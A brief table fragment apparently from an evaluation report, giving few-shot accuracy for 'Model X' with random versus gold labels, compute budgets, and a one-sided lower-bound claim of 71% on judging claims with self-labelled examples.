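| Comparisons at 16 examples | Random labels 68%, gold labels 79% |
| Compute | 5,120 calls to label examples, 24,200 on the tuning questions and 12,200 on the final ones |
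| Settings discarded | None apart from the other numbers of examples in the curve |
| Claim | When it answers at once, Model X can judge at least 71% of such claims correctly with examples it labelled itself (one-sided 95% limit). The test sets no upper limit on what it could do with reasoning, fine-tuning or a better prompt. |
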